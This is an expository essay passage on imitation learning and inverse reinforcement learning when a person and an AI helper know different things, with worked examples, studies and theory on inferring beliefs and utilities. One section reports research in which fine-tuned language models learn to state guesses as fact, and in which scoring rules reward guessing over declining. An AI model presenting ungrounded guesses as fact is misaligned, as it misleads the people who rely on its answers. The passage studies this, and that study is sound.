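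The copier also never learns to find out what the demonstrator already knew. If the demonstrator never takes some action in any situation, every term for that action in the sum above is zero, and the copier never takes it either. A demonstrator who already has the answer doesn't ask a question or turn on a light, so the copier doesn't learn to do so. Weihs and colleagues built a test of this in which the copier starts in a dark maze and can switch on the lights. The demonstrator plans the shortest route from a complete map and ignores the switch, so its directions, though perfect, give the copier no reason to try it.

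Sometimes a copier can find the missing information by chance, but slowly. In another example, a corridor has a goal at one end. The demonstrator knows which end and walks straight there, while the copier moves left or right at random until it can see an end. If each end is ten squares away and the copier sees one square ahead, it needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking towards one end and turning back if the goal isn't there would take 19 on average.

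### Copying only where copying can work

Weihs and colleagues proposed a remedy called ADVISOR. It trains an auxiliary policy by pure imitation and checks, in each situation, how well that policy reproduces the demonstrator's action. If $d(s)$ measures the difference between them, the weight on imitation is

$$w(s)=e^{-\alpha d(s)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the weight falls. The rest of the weight, $1-w(s)$, goes to reinforcement learning. The student therefore copies where the demonstrator's choices are predictable from what it can see, and learns by trial and error where they aren't.

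The test version of Poisoned Doors has four doors and 59,049 possible codes. The table gives average rewards for this game and for two dark mazes. One maze has lava, where a wrong step ends the game, and the other has harmless walls. The maximum score in either maze is 1.

| Training method | Poisoned Doors | Dark maze with lava | Dark maze with walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
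| Imitation | −0.59 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Imitation combined with reinforcement learning | −0.17 | 0 | 0.10 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Imitation scored close to the theoretical prediction of −0.67. ADVISOR probably succeeded in Poisoned Doors because the code never changes. Once a student has learned from rewards to choose door 1, it can copy the code from the demonstrator, whereas a student trained by reinforcement learning alone must guess the code.

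Weihs and colleagues designed several of these tasks to show the imitation gap, so the results on standard tasks are a fairer test. In simulated homes, ADVISOR reached a given point in 88.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 79.0 per cent for reinforcement learning and 76.7 per cent for imitation. When the task was to find an object of a given type, ADVISOR succeeded in 29.9 per cent of attempts, well above imitation's 13.6 per cent but slightly below reinforcement learning's 31.6 per cent. Nearly all the tasks involved navigation.

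ADVISOR also needs a reward signal, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. For a helper, the reward would have to be what the person values, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this.

Another remedy is for the demonstrator to allow for what the copier doesn't know. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) had GPT-4o correct a much smaller language model's failed attempts at household tasks in a text game. GPT-4o, the teacher, knew where every object was and which actions were best. They told it to use this information without revealing it, for example by teaching the student to check the places where mugs are usually kept. The student completed 73.1 per cent of tasks when the teacher used very little of its hidden information, and 91 per cent when it used a moderate amount. When the teacher used too much, the student completed only 5.2 per cent, because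 the student could not have worked out those corrections for itself.

The paper's title compares the student with GPT-4o working *without* the hidden information, which completed 65.7 per cent, so the result doesn't show a student outperforming a teacher that can see everything. It shows that a well-informed demonstrator can teach a less-informed copier if the demonstrator chooses actions the copier could have found. People recorded going about their own business don't adjust their actions in this way.

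### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A copier usually sees its own earlier actions. In the recordings it was trained on, the earlier actions were the demonstrator's, and they carried information about what the demonstrator knew. The copier's own actions carry no such information, but it may treat them as if they did.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this self-delusion and gives a minimal example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on the expert's choices without seeing the arrangement correctly learns that each box has a one-half probability of holding the prize, and that whichever box the expert opens contains it. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random. That choice then enters its history, where the model treats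 it like an expert's choice and predicts the prize with certainty, although the right probability is still one half.

The two ways of updating differ by one factor. Write $\theta$ for the hidden arrangement, $a$ for the action and $r$ for the result. Treating the action as evidence gives

$$P(\theta\mid a,r)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(r\mid\theta,a),$$

while the correct calculation for a self-chosen action leaves out the middle factor:

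$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),r)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(r\mid\theta,a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an intervention, an action whose cause lies outside the system that produced the recordings. The model can learn from the result of such an action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

Adding some noise to the example shows how much the extra factor can distort the model's probabilities. Suppose the expert picks the right box 95 per cent of the time, and opening a box gives only a hint about its contents that is right 80 per cent of the time. The model opens box 1, and the hint indicates that the prize isn't there. The model's probability that the prize is in box 1 should fall from 50 to 20 per cent, but if it counts its own choice as expert evidence, the probability rises to 83 per cent. If it tries box 1 again and gets the same hint, the probability should be 6 per cent,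 but counting both choices as expert evidence raises it to 96 per cent.

Treating past actions as interventions removes the delusion, but the designer has to know the causal structure, in this case that the arrangement came before the choice and influenced the expert. Ortega and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to treat its actions this way if the error signal in training compares its action with what the expert would have done in its place. The corrected model in effect samples a hypothesis about the hidden facts in proportion to its probability, then acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. Under broad conditions, its behaviour converges to the expert's.

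The correction stops the model from drawing false conclusions but does not lead it to gather information, because the model still takes only actions that the expert would take under some hypothesis. In Poisoned Doors it would keep opening doors 2 to $N$, because the good door changes every round and an expert who knows which door is good never uses the code.

Self-delusion does not arise when the copier sees everything the demonstrator saw, because its own action then adds no information about the hidden facts. A helper that knows everything the person knows and more is therefore not at risk of self-delusion.

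### When the helper sees more

Suppose now that the demonstrator sees only $o$ and the helper sees the full situation $s$. The demonstrator's behaviour is the same in every situation that looks like $o$ to them, so there is nothing to average, and the formula becomes

$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a\mid s)=\pi_D(a\mid o).$$

A helper that imitates the person doesn't use its extra knowledge. For example, if a person buys lottery tickets at random and the helper knows the winning number, that number doesn't help predict which ticket the person buys. A helper trained to predict the person's purchases therefore learns to ignore the number and also buys at random.

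A perfect copy therefore gets the same return as the demonstrator, which is enough to meet the usual formal goal of imitation learning. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) defines this goal as finding, with high probability, a policy whose expected return is at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ below the expert's. A copier that knows a winning lottery number can meet this goal without using the number.

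Imitation can still improve on the demonstrator in other respects. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* points out that a copier frees a human expert from having to be present, though it is not generally meant to find better solutions than the expert. When the expert is a slow computer program, a trained network can be faster and handle much larger problems.

A copier can also make fewer mistakes than the demonstrator. In a reversed version of Poisoned Doors, the person knows the code but not the good door, and the helper knows both. The person uses the code in 90 per cent of rounds, but in the rest they forget it and open one of the other three doors at random. An exact copier reproduces these lapses, but one that always takes the person's most common action avoids them.

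| Helper | What it does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copier | Uses the code 90% of the time | 0.83 |
| Copier of the most common action | Always uses the code | 1 |
| Preference-following, person's trust below 75% | Always uses the code | 1 |
| Preference-following, person's trust above 75% | Opens the good door | 2 |
| Utility-maximising | Opens the good door | 2 |

The person's trust in the helper is the probability $q$ they assign to the helper having the right door. Opening the door the helper picks is worth $2q-2(1-q)$ to the person, which is more than the certain 1 from using the code when $q$ exceeds 75 per cent. With that much trust, a helper that follows the person's preferences can use knowledge the person lacks, as Demski told Shah, but one that copies the person never can. Shah's comparison with imitation fits only people who trust the helper too little to let it depart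 from what they would do themselves.

Combining demonstrators can raise the copier's performance further. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, noted that many methods assume a single expert, and that with several a designer must decide whom to imitate or how to combine them. If three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. People also know different things, so a copier trained on a chemist and a lawyer may have a wider range than either. None of this helps with something that no demonstrator knew. A million people buying random tickets don't reveal the winning number, however cleverly a copier combines their choices. (Amplification tries to raise the limit by giving the demonstrator AI help.)

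### Language models trained on people's answers

Developers first train a language model to predict a very large collection of text, which gives it most of its factual knowledge. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, many of them written by people. This fine-tuning is behavioural cloning, with the question as the situation and the answer as the action. The model receives the question but not the writer's knowledge.

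When the writer of a training example knows more than the model, the answer relies on information the model doesn't have. For example, a writer asked where the town of Benedict is writes "Hubbard County". A model with no information about Benedict learns from such examples to name a specific place anyway. If writers answer only the questions they can answer, the examples never contain "I don't know", and the model never learns to say it. When a writer knows less than the model and writes "I don't know", the model learns to withhold what it knows.

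Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture that training a model on answers from writers who know more than it does encourages it to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. They credit the conjecture to John Schulman, Leo Gao, Yoav Goldberg and others. They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times to find out which answers it already knew, then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

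The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and had learned few of them by the time its test accuracy peaked. Further training lowered accuracy. According to a linear fit, learning a training set of known facts raised test accuracy by about 7 points, while learning a set of unknown facts lowered it by about 8. After prolonged training on unknown facts alone, accuracy on the test facts the model had known best fell to 56 per cent, from 96 at the peak. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

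They also replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". Their figures for a half-and-half mixture, measured at the peak, imply the following shares of all test questions.

| Answers to unknown training questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of right answers by nearly 7 points. These labels matched the gaps in the model's knowledge. Labels from writers whose gaps were unrelated to the model's would presumably suppress more correct answers, though this experiment didn't test that.

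Later research has cast doubt on part of the imitation explanation. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage in three other models, where learning unknown facts lowered accuracy by about 15 points on facts the models had known. They then compared three possible causes: the model copies a habit of answering regardless of what it knows, it runs out of room for facts, or new facts interfere with similar ones already stored.

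To separate these, they taught models up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers. Both sets gave the model the same practice in asserting things it hadn't known. With a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on the name-like places and by at most 4 after training on the identifiers. With ten thousand facts, mixtures of the two reduced accuracy by amounts in between, and the drop grew steadily as the names became more similar to real ones.

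If the models had only been copying a habit of answering, the two kinds of name should have done similar damage. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that interference was the main cause. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting from its earlier answers, cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. So most of the harm that Gekhman and colleagues measured may have been forgetting, which can happen without the model copying any difference in knowledge.

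However, Kaplan and colleagues counted an error as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the question correctly. The imitation explanation is mainly about questions the model could never answer, and predicts that it will answer them in whatever way the writers did. A 2024 experiment by Kang and colleagues supports this prediction. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions in the way their training data had responded to unfamiliar examples. We would expect this from the averaging result if unfamiliar questions look much alike to a model. Interference therefore better explains errors about facts a model loses, while imitation remains a good explanation for guesses about facts it never had.

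In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed a rival explanation for guessing, which is that grading rewards it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the threshold $L/(G+L)$ from the disputed plan is one half, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. If so, a model could learn to guess even from writers who knew exactly what it knew, as long as developers trained or selected it by such scores.

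The figures from Gekhman and colleagues show how the scoring rule could matter. When only right answers count, the model that never declines scores 43.0 and the model that learned to say "I don't know" scores 36.3. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, they score −14.0 and 13.9. The two explanations are compatible, since fine-tuning could teach a model to guess and grading could then keep developers from correcting it. A developer who fixed the training examples but still judged models by right answers would have ranked the better-behaved model lower here.

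## What inverse reinforcement learning infers when person and helper hold different information

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is meant to let a helper use knowledge the person lacks, which a helper that only imitates the person can't do. Whether it succeeds depends on how the helper infers the person's aims from their actions. Bayesian IRL makes each step of that inference explicit.

1. The helper lists the rewards the person might be pursuing and gives each a probability, called the prior.
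2. It adopts a model of choice, which gives the probability of each action under each reward.
3. It observes what the person does.
4. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the probability of the observed actions under that reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These revised probabilities are the posterior.
5. It plans, choosing the action with the highest expected reward under the posterior.

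Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 post that Shah later included in a sequence on value learning, write the inference as

$$P(R\mid s_{0:n},a_{0:n})\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_{i=0}^{n}P(a_i\mid s_i,R),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $s_i$ the situation and $a_i$ the action. The last factor makes the person's choice depend on the real situation, but people act on what they think the situation is. If $b_i$ stands for what the person believed at the time, the factor should be $P(a_i\mid b_i,R)$. The helper therefore needs the person's beliefs in step 2 and its own in step 5. If it uses its own in both, it will treat the person's ignorance as a sign of what they want.

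### A commuter and a closed bridge

A commuter can take a north road or a south road to work. The north road normally takes 10 minutes and the south road 15. Today a bridge on the north road is closed, and the detour raises the time to 30 minutes. The helper knows this, and it sees the commuter turn onto the north road.

The helper considers two explanations, each with a prior probability of 0.5: the commuter wants to arrive quickly, or the commuter likes the river. A commuter who wants to arrive quickly is noisily rational and picks each road with a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{minutes}/5}$, where "minutes" is how long they expect the trip to take on that road. A commuter who likes the river goes north 95 per cent of the time, whatever the traffic.

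If the commuter hasn't heard about the bridge, a speed-seeker goes north with probability

$$\frac{e^{-10/5}}{e^{-10/5}+e^{-15/5}}\approx 0.73,$$

and the posterior probability of speed is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.73}{0.5\times0.73+0.5\times0.95}\approx 0.43.$$

If the commuter has heard, the 10 in the first formula becomes 30. A speed-seeker would then go north only about 5 per cent of the time, by mistake.

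| The helper assumes the commuter | Chance that a speed-seeker goes north | Posterior for speed | Posterior for the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not know of the closure | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| knew of the closure | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The helper saw the same turn and used the same prior in both rows. Changing only its assumption about what the commuter knew took it from almost undecided to nearly certain.

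Suppose the helper now controls the car's navigation and can still switch to the south road without penalty. Switching would save a speed-seeker 15 minutes, but a river-lover would miss the river. Suppose that is as bad for a river-lover as losing 5 minutes is for a speed-seeker. A helper that assumes ignorance expects switching to gain the equivalent of almost 4 minutes, so it reroutes the car, while a helper that assumes knowledge expects a loss of about 4 minutes and stays on the north road. The two helpers decide differently whenever missing the river is as bad as losing between about 0.75 and 11.5 minutes.

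If the river is worth more than that, both helpers drive north. It is worth more if the river-lover's 95 per cent comes from the same formula as the speed-seeker's choices, because the implied value is then 14.7 minutes. The assumption about what the commuter knows still matters, because the helper might be able to mention the bridge and let the commuter choose. Mentioning it is worth about 6 minutes on average if the commuter hasn't heard, and nothing if they have.

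A wrong assumption can also distort what the helper infers on later days. Suppose the commuter drives north, finds the bridge closed, and goes south the next morning, now knowing about the closure. A helper that had correctly assumed ignorance on the first day raises its probability for speed from 0.43 to 0.94. A helper that had assumed knowledge raises it only from 0.05 to 0.49, so it is still undecided after evidence that should have been decisive.

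A pure copier trained on the first trip drives north. It doesn't infer why the commuter did so or what they knew, so it can't be wrong about either. If the commuter wants speed, this route wastes 15 minutes of their time. The helper that wrongly assumed the commuter was informed also drives north, so on this trip its inference gains nothing over copying.

Imitation learning and IRL differ when circumstances change. Suppose the commuter moves to a town with a 20-minute main road and a 40-minute road by a lake, which a river-lover would enjoy just as much. The copier has no recording from the new town to copy. The IRL helper, 95 per cent sure that the commuter loves the river, takes the lake road. If the commuter actually wants speed, they arrive 20 minutes later than they could have. IRL lets a helper apply what it has inferred to new situations, so a wrong inference can cause mistakes there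 too.

None of this favours either of Demski's two aims, because both depend on a correct account of the beliefs behind the observed choice. A preference-following helper also has to work out what the commuter believes and values, and it too would reroute a commuter who wants the fastest route and accepts that the bridge is closed.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

A helper that doesn't know whether the commuter had heard can treat this as one more unknown. If it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, independently of what the commuter wants, it has four hypotheses instead of two. After the turn north, the posterior for speed is 0.29. The two unknowns are also no longer independent, because if the commuter is a speed-seeker, there is now a 94 per cent chance that they hadn't heard.

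*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula for such joint inference. For a single choice, where $g$ is the person's goal, $b$ what they believe, $s$ the state of the world and $a$ the action, it reduces to

$$P(g,b\mid a)\;\propto\;P(g)\,P(a\mid b,g)\sum_{s}P(b\mid s)\,P(s).$$

The factor $P(a\mid b,g)$ describes how the person chooses given their beliefs, and $P(b\mid s)$ describes how those beliefs depend on the world. For a series of choices, the full formula also includes how the world and the person's beliefs change after each action. If the person knows everything about their surroundings, $b$ equals $s$ and the formula needs no separate term for beliefs.

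That assumption is useful when the person knows more than the helper, because the person's actions are then evidence about the world. Suppose the commuter knows whether the bridge is open or closed, and the helper thinks open and closed are equally likely. If the commuter goes south, the helper's probability that the bridge is closed rises from 50 to 76 per cent, and its probability that the commuter wants speed rises to 92 per cent.

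Joint inference produces plausible results in small examples. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) described a person by five unknowns: their utilities, their beliefs, how noisy their choices are, how steeply they discount the future, and whether they foresee their own temptations. The discounting was hyperbolic, so a person could prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. They then calculated a posterior over all five unknowns from a person's path through a small grid of streets with places to eat.

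In one example, the person takes a long way round to a vegetarian café. The route bypasses a doughnut shop and passes a closed noodle shop. The person may have been avoiding the doughnuts, wandering, or hoping for noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. As in the commuter example, the posterior links the person's taste for noodles to their belief about the shop. The path is strong evidence that they like noodles if they were confident that the shop was open, and no evidence about noodles otherwise.

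Evans and his co-authors had no record of what such a person really wanted, so they compared the program's inferences with those of human judges. Forty people wrote explanations of the walk past the noodle shop, and 31 explained a second path, on which the person passes a nearby doughnut shop and goes to a more distant one. For both paths, the program's three most likely explanations were the same as the judges'. False beliefs and simple preferences scored above temptation. In another test, 50 judges saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the judges (plus or minus 7 points) also thought so. A program without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts.

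These results show that the program reasons about people much as humans do, but not that either infers people's preferences correctly. Evans and colleagues acknowledged this when they called for alternatives to human judgement as a standard. The margin of error in the last test also includes an even split.

### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

The commuter was wrong about a single fact, but people can also be wrong in general about how their actions affect the world, as when someone brakes on ice as if it were dry road. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models such a person as choosing nearly optimally according to their own mistaken idea of the dynamics, meaning how actions lead to results.

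The method first uses the person's attempts at tasks with known rewards to find the dynamics under which those attempts would have made most sense. It then uses these dynamics to interpret what the person does on tasks with unknown rewards. Several known tasks are necessary because, with only one, the assumption that the person expects every action to lead straight to the target could explain any behaviour.

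In one simulation, a user moved around a grid of 49 squares with buttons that didn't do what they thought, so the left button might move them down. Ordinary IRL, which assumed that the user understood the buttons, failed to learn the right rewards. A two-stage method succeeded by first learning the user's beliefs about the buttons from tasks with known rewards, then using those beliefs in IRL. A third method, which estimated beliefs and rewards from the same behaviour, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The researchers note that the two-stage method could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the beliefs too hard to learn.

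In another study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags. Most players crashed often. According to the method, their actions would have suited a slower version of the game, with weaker forces. An assistant then used each key press to work out where the player seemed to expect the craft to go, and chose the action that would take it there in the real game. Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without.

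| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |

With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were highly significant ($F(1,11)=109.58$ and $126.33$, both with $p<0.0001$). A system that copied the players' key presses would have reproduced their crashes. The first two rows of the table are the most relevant to Demski and Shah's dispute. The assistant replaced the players' own actions, yet they felt much more strongly that it had carried out what they intended.

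The study compared the assistant only with no assistance, and the assistant made the craft 30 per cent slower, so some of the benefit may have come from an easier pace. The assistant inferred only where a player wanted to go next, and the test of inferring rewards used simulated users. Reddy and colleagues described the beliefs in their continuous tasks with at most seven numbers, far fewer than it would take to describe what a person believes about medicine or the economy.

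### Recovering exploration that nobody demonstrated

IRL may also help when the demonstrator knows more than the helper. A helper that only copies such a demonstrator never learns to look for information. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, proposed inferring what the demonstrator wanted and then planning for a helper that has to gather information itself.

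They illustrate this with a version of a classic puzzle. Behind one of two doors is gold, worth 10, and behind the other a tiger, worth −100. The expert knows which is which and opens the right door. The helper doesn't know, but it can listen for the tiger at a cost of 1. A copier sees experts open each door half the time, so it opens one at random and gets −45 on average. If listening always reveals the tiger, a helper that listens first gets 9. (Both figures ignore a small discount for delay.)

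The method has three phases. First, Bayesian IRL infers from the demonstrations that the expert likes gold and avoids tigers. The second phase is needed because the expert never listened, so the demonstrations contain no information about how bad listening is, and IRL may rate it as badly as anything else the expert avoided. The designer therefore has to specify which actions count as exploration and supply a second prior for the penalty for exploring. In the third phase, planning, the helper practises in a simulator without seeing any rewards and learns the best policy given its uncertainty about the doors.

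With perfect hearing, this prior can be very inaccurate and the helper will still listen. It gets 10 minus the penalty for listening if it listens, and −45 if it guesses, so listening is better as long as the penalty is less than 55. A designer whose estimate is twenty times the true penalty would still get a helper that listens. In the general version of the puzzle, hearing was imperfect, so the helper also had to decide how often to listen. When the prior made listening nearly as good as finding gold, the helper listened more and found the gold more often. When the prior made the two equally good, it listened for ever and never opened a door. As the penalty for listening increased, it listened less.

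Vuorio and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger maze, which the helper saw as an image. With a suitable prior, the helper did about as well as one trained on a hand-written reward. Without the prior, it began by picking a door at random, as a copier would. Very high or low values for the prior led to too much or too little exploration, but a range of middle values worked about equally well.

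Another of their experiments tested what happens when IRL ignores what the expert saw. An expert travelled to a goal worth 2 and preferred a route that avoided a penalty of 1, but that route was usually closed. One version of IRL took account of which route was open on each trip, and the other averaged over all trips. To fit the expert's frequent use of the penalised route, the averaging version learned rewards that made that route attractive. A helper trained on those rewards did worse than one trained on the true rewards, while a helper trained on the other version's rewards did equally well. This reverses the commuter's problem, because here the expert knew about the closure and the learner didn't take it into account. In both cases, a detour looks like a preference to the learner.

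Unlike ADVISOR, the remedy that Weihs and colleagues proposed, this method doesn't need a reward signal. It does need a simulator, features from which to build the reward, limits on how good or bad any outcome can be, and the prior on exploration. The limits matter a great deal because, although the demonstrations show that the expert avoids the tiger, the figure of −100 comes from the designers, who describe their limits as arbitrary. For convenience, the experiments also gave the learner the correct calculation of what the expert had known. They therefore show that inferred rewards can restore missing exploration when the learner is given the right model of the expert's knowledge, but they don't show how a helper would acquire that model.

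### When the model of the person is wrong

The main objection to IRL is that its model of the person will always be wrong somewhere. Steinhardt and Evans gave everyday examples. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, IRL that assumes the person has full knowledge infers that they wanted a walk. If someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work, they may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. If someone keeps forgetting a password, IRL infers that they enjoy resetting it. Conversely, a sensible plan can look irrational when the person knows more than the model assumes.

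Steinhardt and Evans argue that checking how well a model predicts behaviour is a weak way to catch such errors. Someone might do a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks would predict 99 per cent of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small mistakes about how the work leads to the goal would bring it below 99 per cent. Selecting models by accuracy could therefore favour the one that is wrong about what the person values. That model would become inaccurate as soon as a short cut appeared, because it would predict that the person goes on with the boring work.

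*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses mathematically how large an error in the model of the person's behaviour IRL can tolerate when the learner has unlimited data. If the helper assumes that the person is noisily rational but is wrong about how often they make mistakes, it still infers a reward that ranks every policy correctly. If the person's mistakes follow some other pattern, but they still take the best actions most often in every situation, the inferred reward at least has the right optimal policies. A helper that assumes the person never makes mistakes has no such tolerance for error.

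None of the standard models is robust to a mistaken assumption about the dynamics the person plans with, or about how much the person discounts the future. An ignorant commuter thinks the north road leads to work in 10 minutes, so they plan with the wrong dynamics. A helper that assumes they planned with the right dynamics makes this kind of mistake.

In that first paper, Skalse and Abate required the inferred reward to have exactly the right optimal policies. They supposed that an almost correct model would lead to a similar reward, but left the question for later. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. At 0.5 the rewards are nearly orthogonal, so one is almost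 no guide to the other. However small the error about the dynamics or the discount rate, the standard models do not guarantee an inferred reward closer than 0.5 to the true one.

A tiny error about what a person believes can greatly change the reward a helper infers. Suppose a person crosses an old bridge to save 5 minutes, believing that it has a one in ten million chance of collapsing and killing them. If they are acting rationally, they must value their life at less than 50 million minutes, or about 95 years. A helper that assumes they believed the chance was one in a million will conclude that they value their life at less than 5 million minutes, or under ten years. The two probabilities differ by less than one in a million, but the difference matters because the reward at stake is so large. The theorem depends on pairs of rewards that lead to the same behaviour under one account of the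 dynamics but differ greatly under another.

Skalse and Abate also showed that small differences between a person's real behaviour and the model's account of it can lead to errors of almost any size on their scale. This is partly because people with very weak preferences behave almost alike, even if those preferences are opposite. This result is less alarming than the one about dynamics because their scale ignores how strongly a person cares. A complete reversal of a very weak preference counts as a maximal error, although it may do the person little harm.

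These results describe what a method can guarantee in the worst case, and don't establish how large the errors usually are. Narrowing down the possible rewards in advance can help, as the commuter example shows. If the commuter expects the north road to take 10 minutes and the helper thinks they expect 11, the helper's posterior for speed moves only from 0.43 to 0.42, because it is considering just two rewards. But the true reward has to be among those it considers, and it isn't if the commuter goes north to drop a child at school.

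There is also some evidence that better models help in practice. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate cite experiments from 2021 by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model of the person can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that these shrink as the model improves. Learning the model from data has proved harder. A team led by Shah tried this in 2019, learning the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps, and reported significant practical difficulties. (Learning both at once from the same behaviour faces a deeper obstacle, since different combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain it equally well.)

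Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously, inspecting the rewards it infers and combining it with other sources of information. They also note that accuracy matters less when IRL is used only for imitation. A helper that is wrong about both the commuter's knowledge and their love of rivers can still predict that they will turn north, because the two errors cancel. The errors no longer cancel once the helper plans with its own knowledge, and Shah preferred IRL to imitation because it allows such planning.

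## Whether a person's utility can be separated from their beliefs

To plan with its own knowledge, a helper has to adopt the person's utility function but not their beliefs. That assumes the helper can tell the two apart. Decision theorists have known for decades that choices alone may not be enough to separate them, even if the person is perfectly rational and the helper knows every choice they would make.

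Suppose someone can choose one of two free tickets. One pays 10 dollars if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays 1 dollar if it is sunny. They choose the rain ticket. They might be a sceptic, who thinks rain is unlikely and values a dollar equally in any weather, or a homebody, who thinks rain is as likely as sun but has less use for money on a wet day.

| | Chance of rain | Utility of winning if it rains | Utility of winning if it is sunny | Expected utility, rain ticket | Expected utility, sun ticket |
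|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Homebody | 0.5 | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.8 |

A dollar has a utility of 1 for the sceptic in any weather, while for the homebody it has a utility of 0.4 in rain and 1.6 in sunshine. Any bet on the weather has the same expected utility for both, whatever the prizes, so we cannot tell from such bets which of the two the person is.

Suppose the helper puts the chance of rain at 15 per cent and combines this with the person's utilities. For a sceptic, the rain ticket is worth 1.5 and the sun ticket 0.85, so the helper takes the rain ticket. For a homebody, the rain ticket is worth 0.6 and the sun ticket 1.36, so it takes the sun ticket. Whenever the helper puts the chance of rain between 9.1 and 28.6 per cent, its choice depends on whether the person is described as a sceptic or a homebody.

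Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the general recipe. Let $\pi(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ and $u(x)$ the utility of outcome $x$. Choose any positive, bounded weight $\gamma(s)$ for each state, multiply the probability by it and divide the utility by it:

$$\hat\pi(s)=\frac{\pi(s)\,\gamma(s)}{\sum_{s'}\pi(s')\,\gamma(s')},\qquad \hat u(x,s)=\frac{u(x)}{\gamma(s)}.$$

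The new pair leads to the same choices as the old one. Weights of 2.5 for rain and 0.625 for sun convert the sceptic's beliefs and utilities into the homebody's. Other weights give other pairs, so infinitely many combinations of belief and utility fit the same behaviour.

### Savage's assumption and Aumann's letter

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from choices, needs this assumption to produce a single set of probabilities. Karni points out that the assumption doesn't follow from Savage's axioms and that no choice could refute it. Under this assumption, we would conclude that the person with the rain ticket is a sceptic only because we had already ruled out that they are a homebody.

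The economist Robert Aumann objected to separating utility from beliefs in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* (Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022) retells his example. A man loves his wife, who needs a routine but dangerous operation. He can bet 100 dollars on her survival or on the toss of a coin. Even if he thinks she is as likely to survive as to die, he may prefer to bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him if she died.

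Suppose 100 dollars would be worth 100 units of utility to him if she survives and 10 if she does not. The bet on her survival is then worth 50 units to him and the bet on the coin 27.5. He would value a lottery ticket with a 91 per cent chance of paying 100 dollars as highly as the bet on her survival. Anyone who assumed that money always has the same value to him would conclude that he gives her a 91 per cent chance of surviving.

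Baccelli (2015) adds in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that the husband might be a surgeon whose opinion his wife wants before she decides whether to have the operation. If someone inferred his opinion from his bets and reported it to her, she would hear 91 per cent when he believes 50 per cent.

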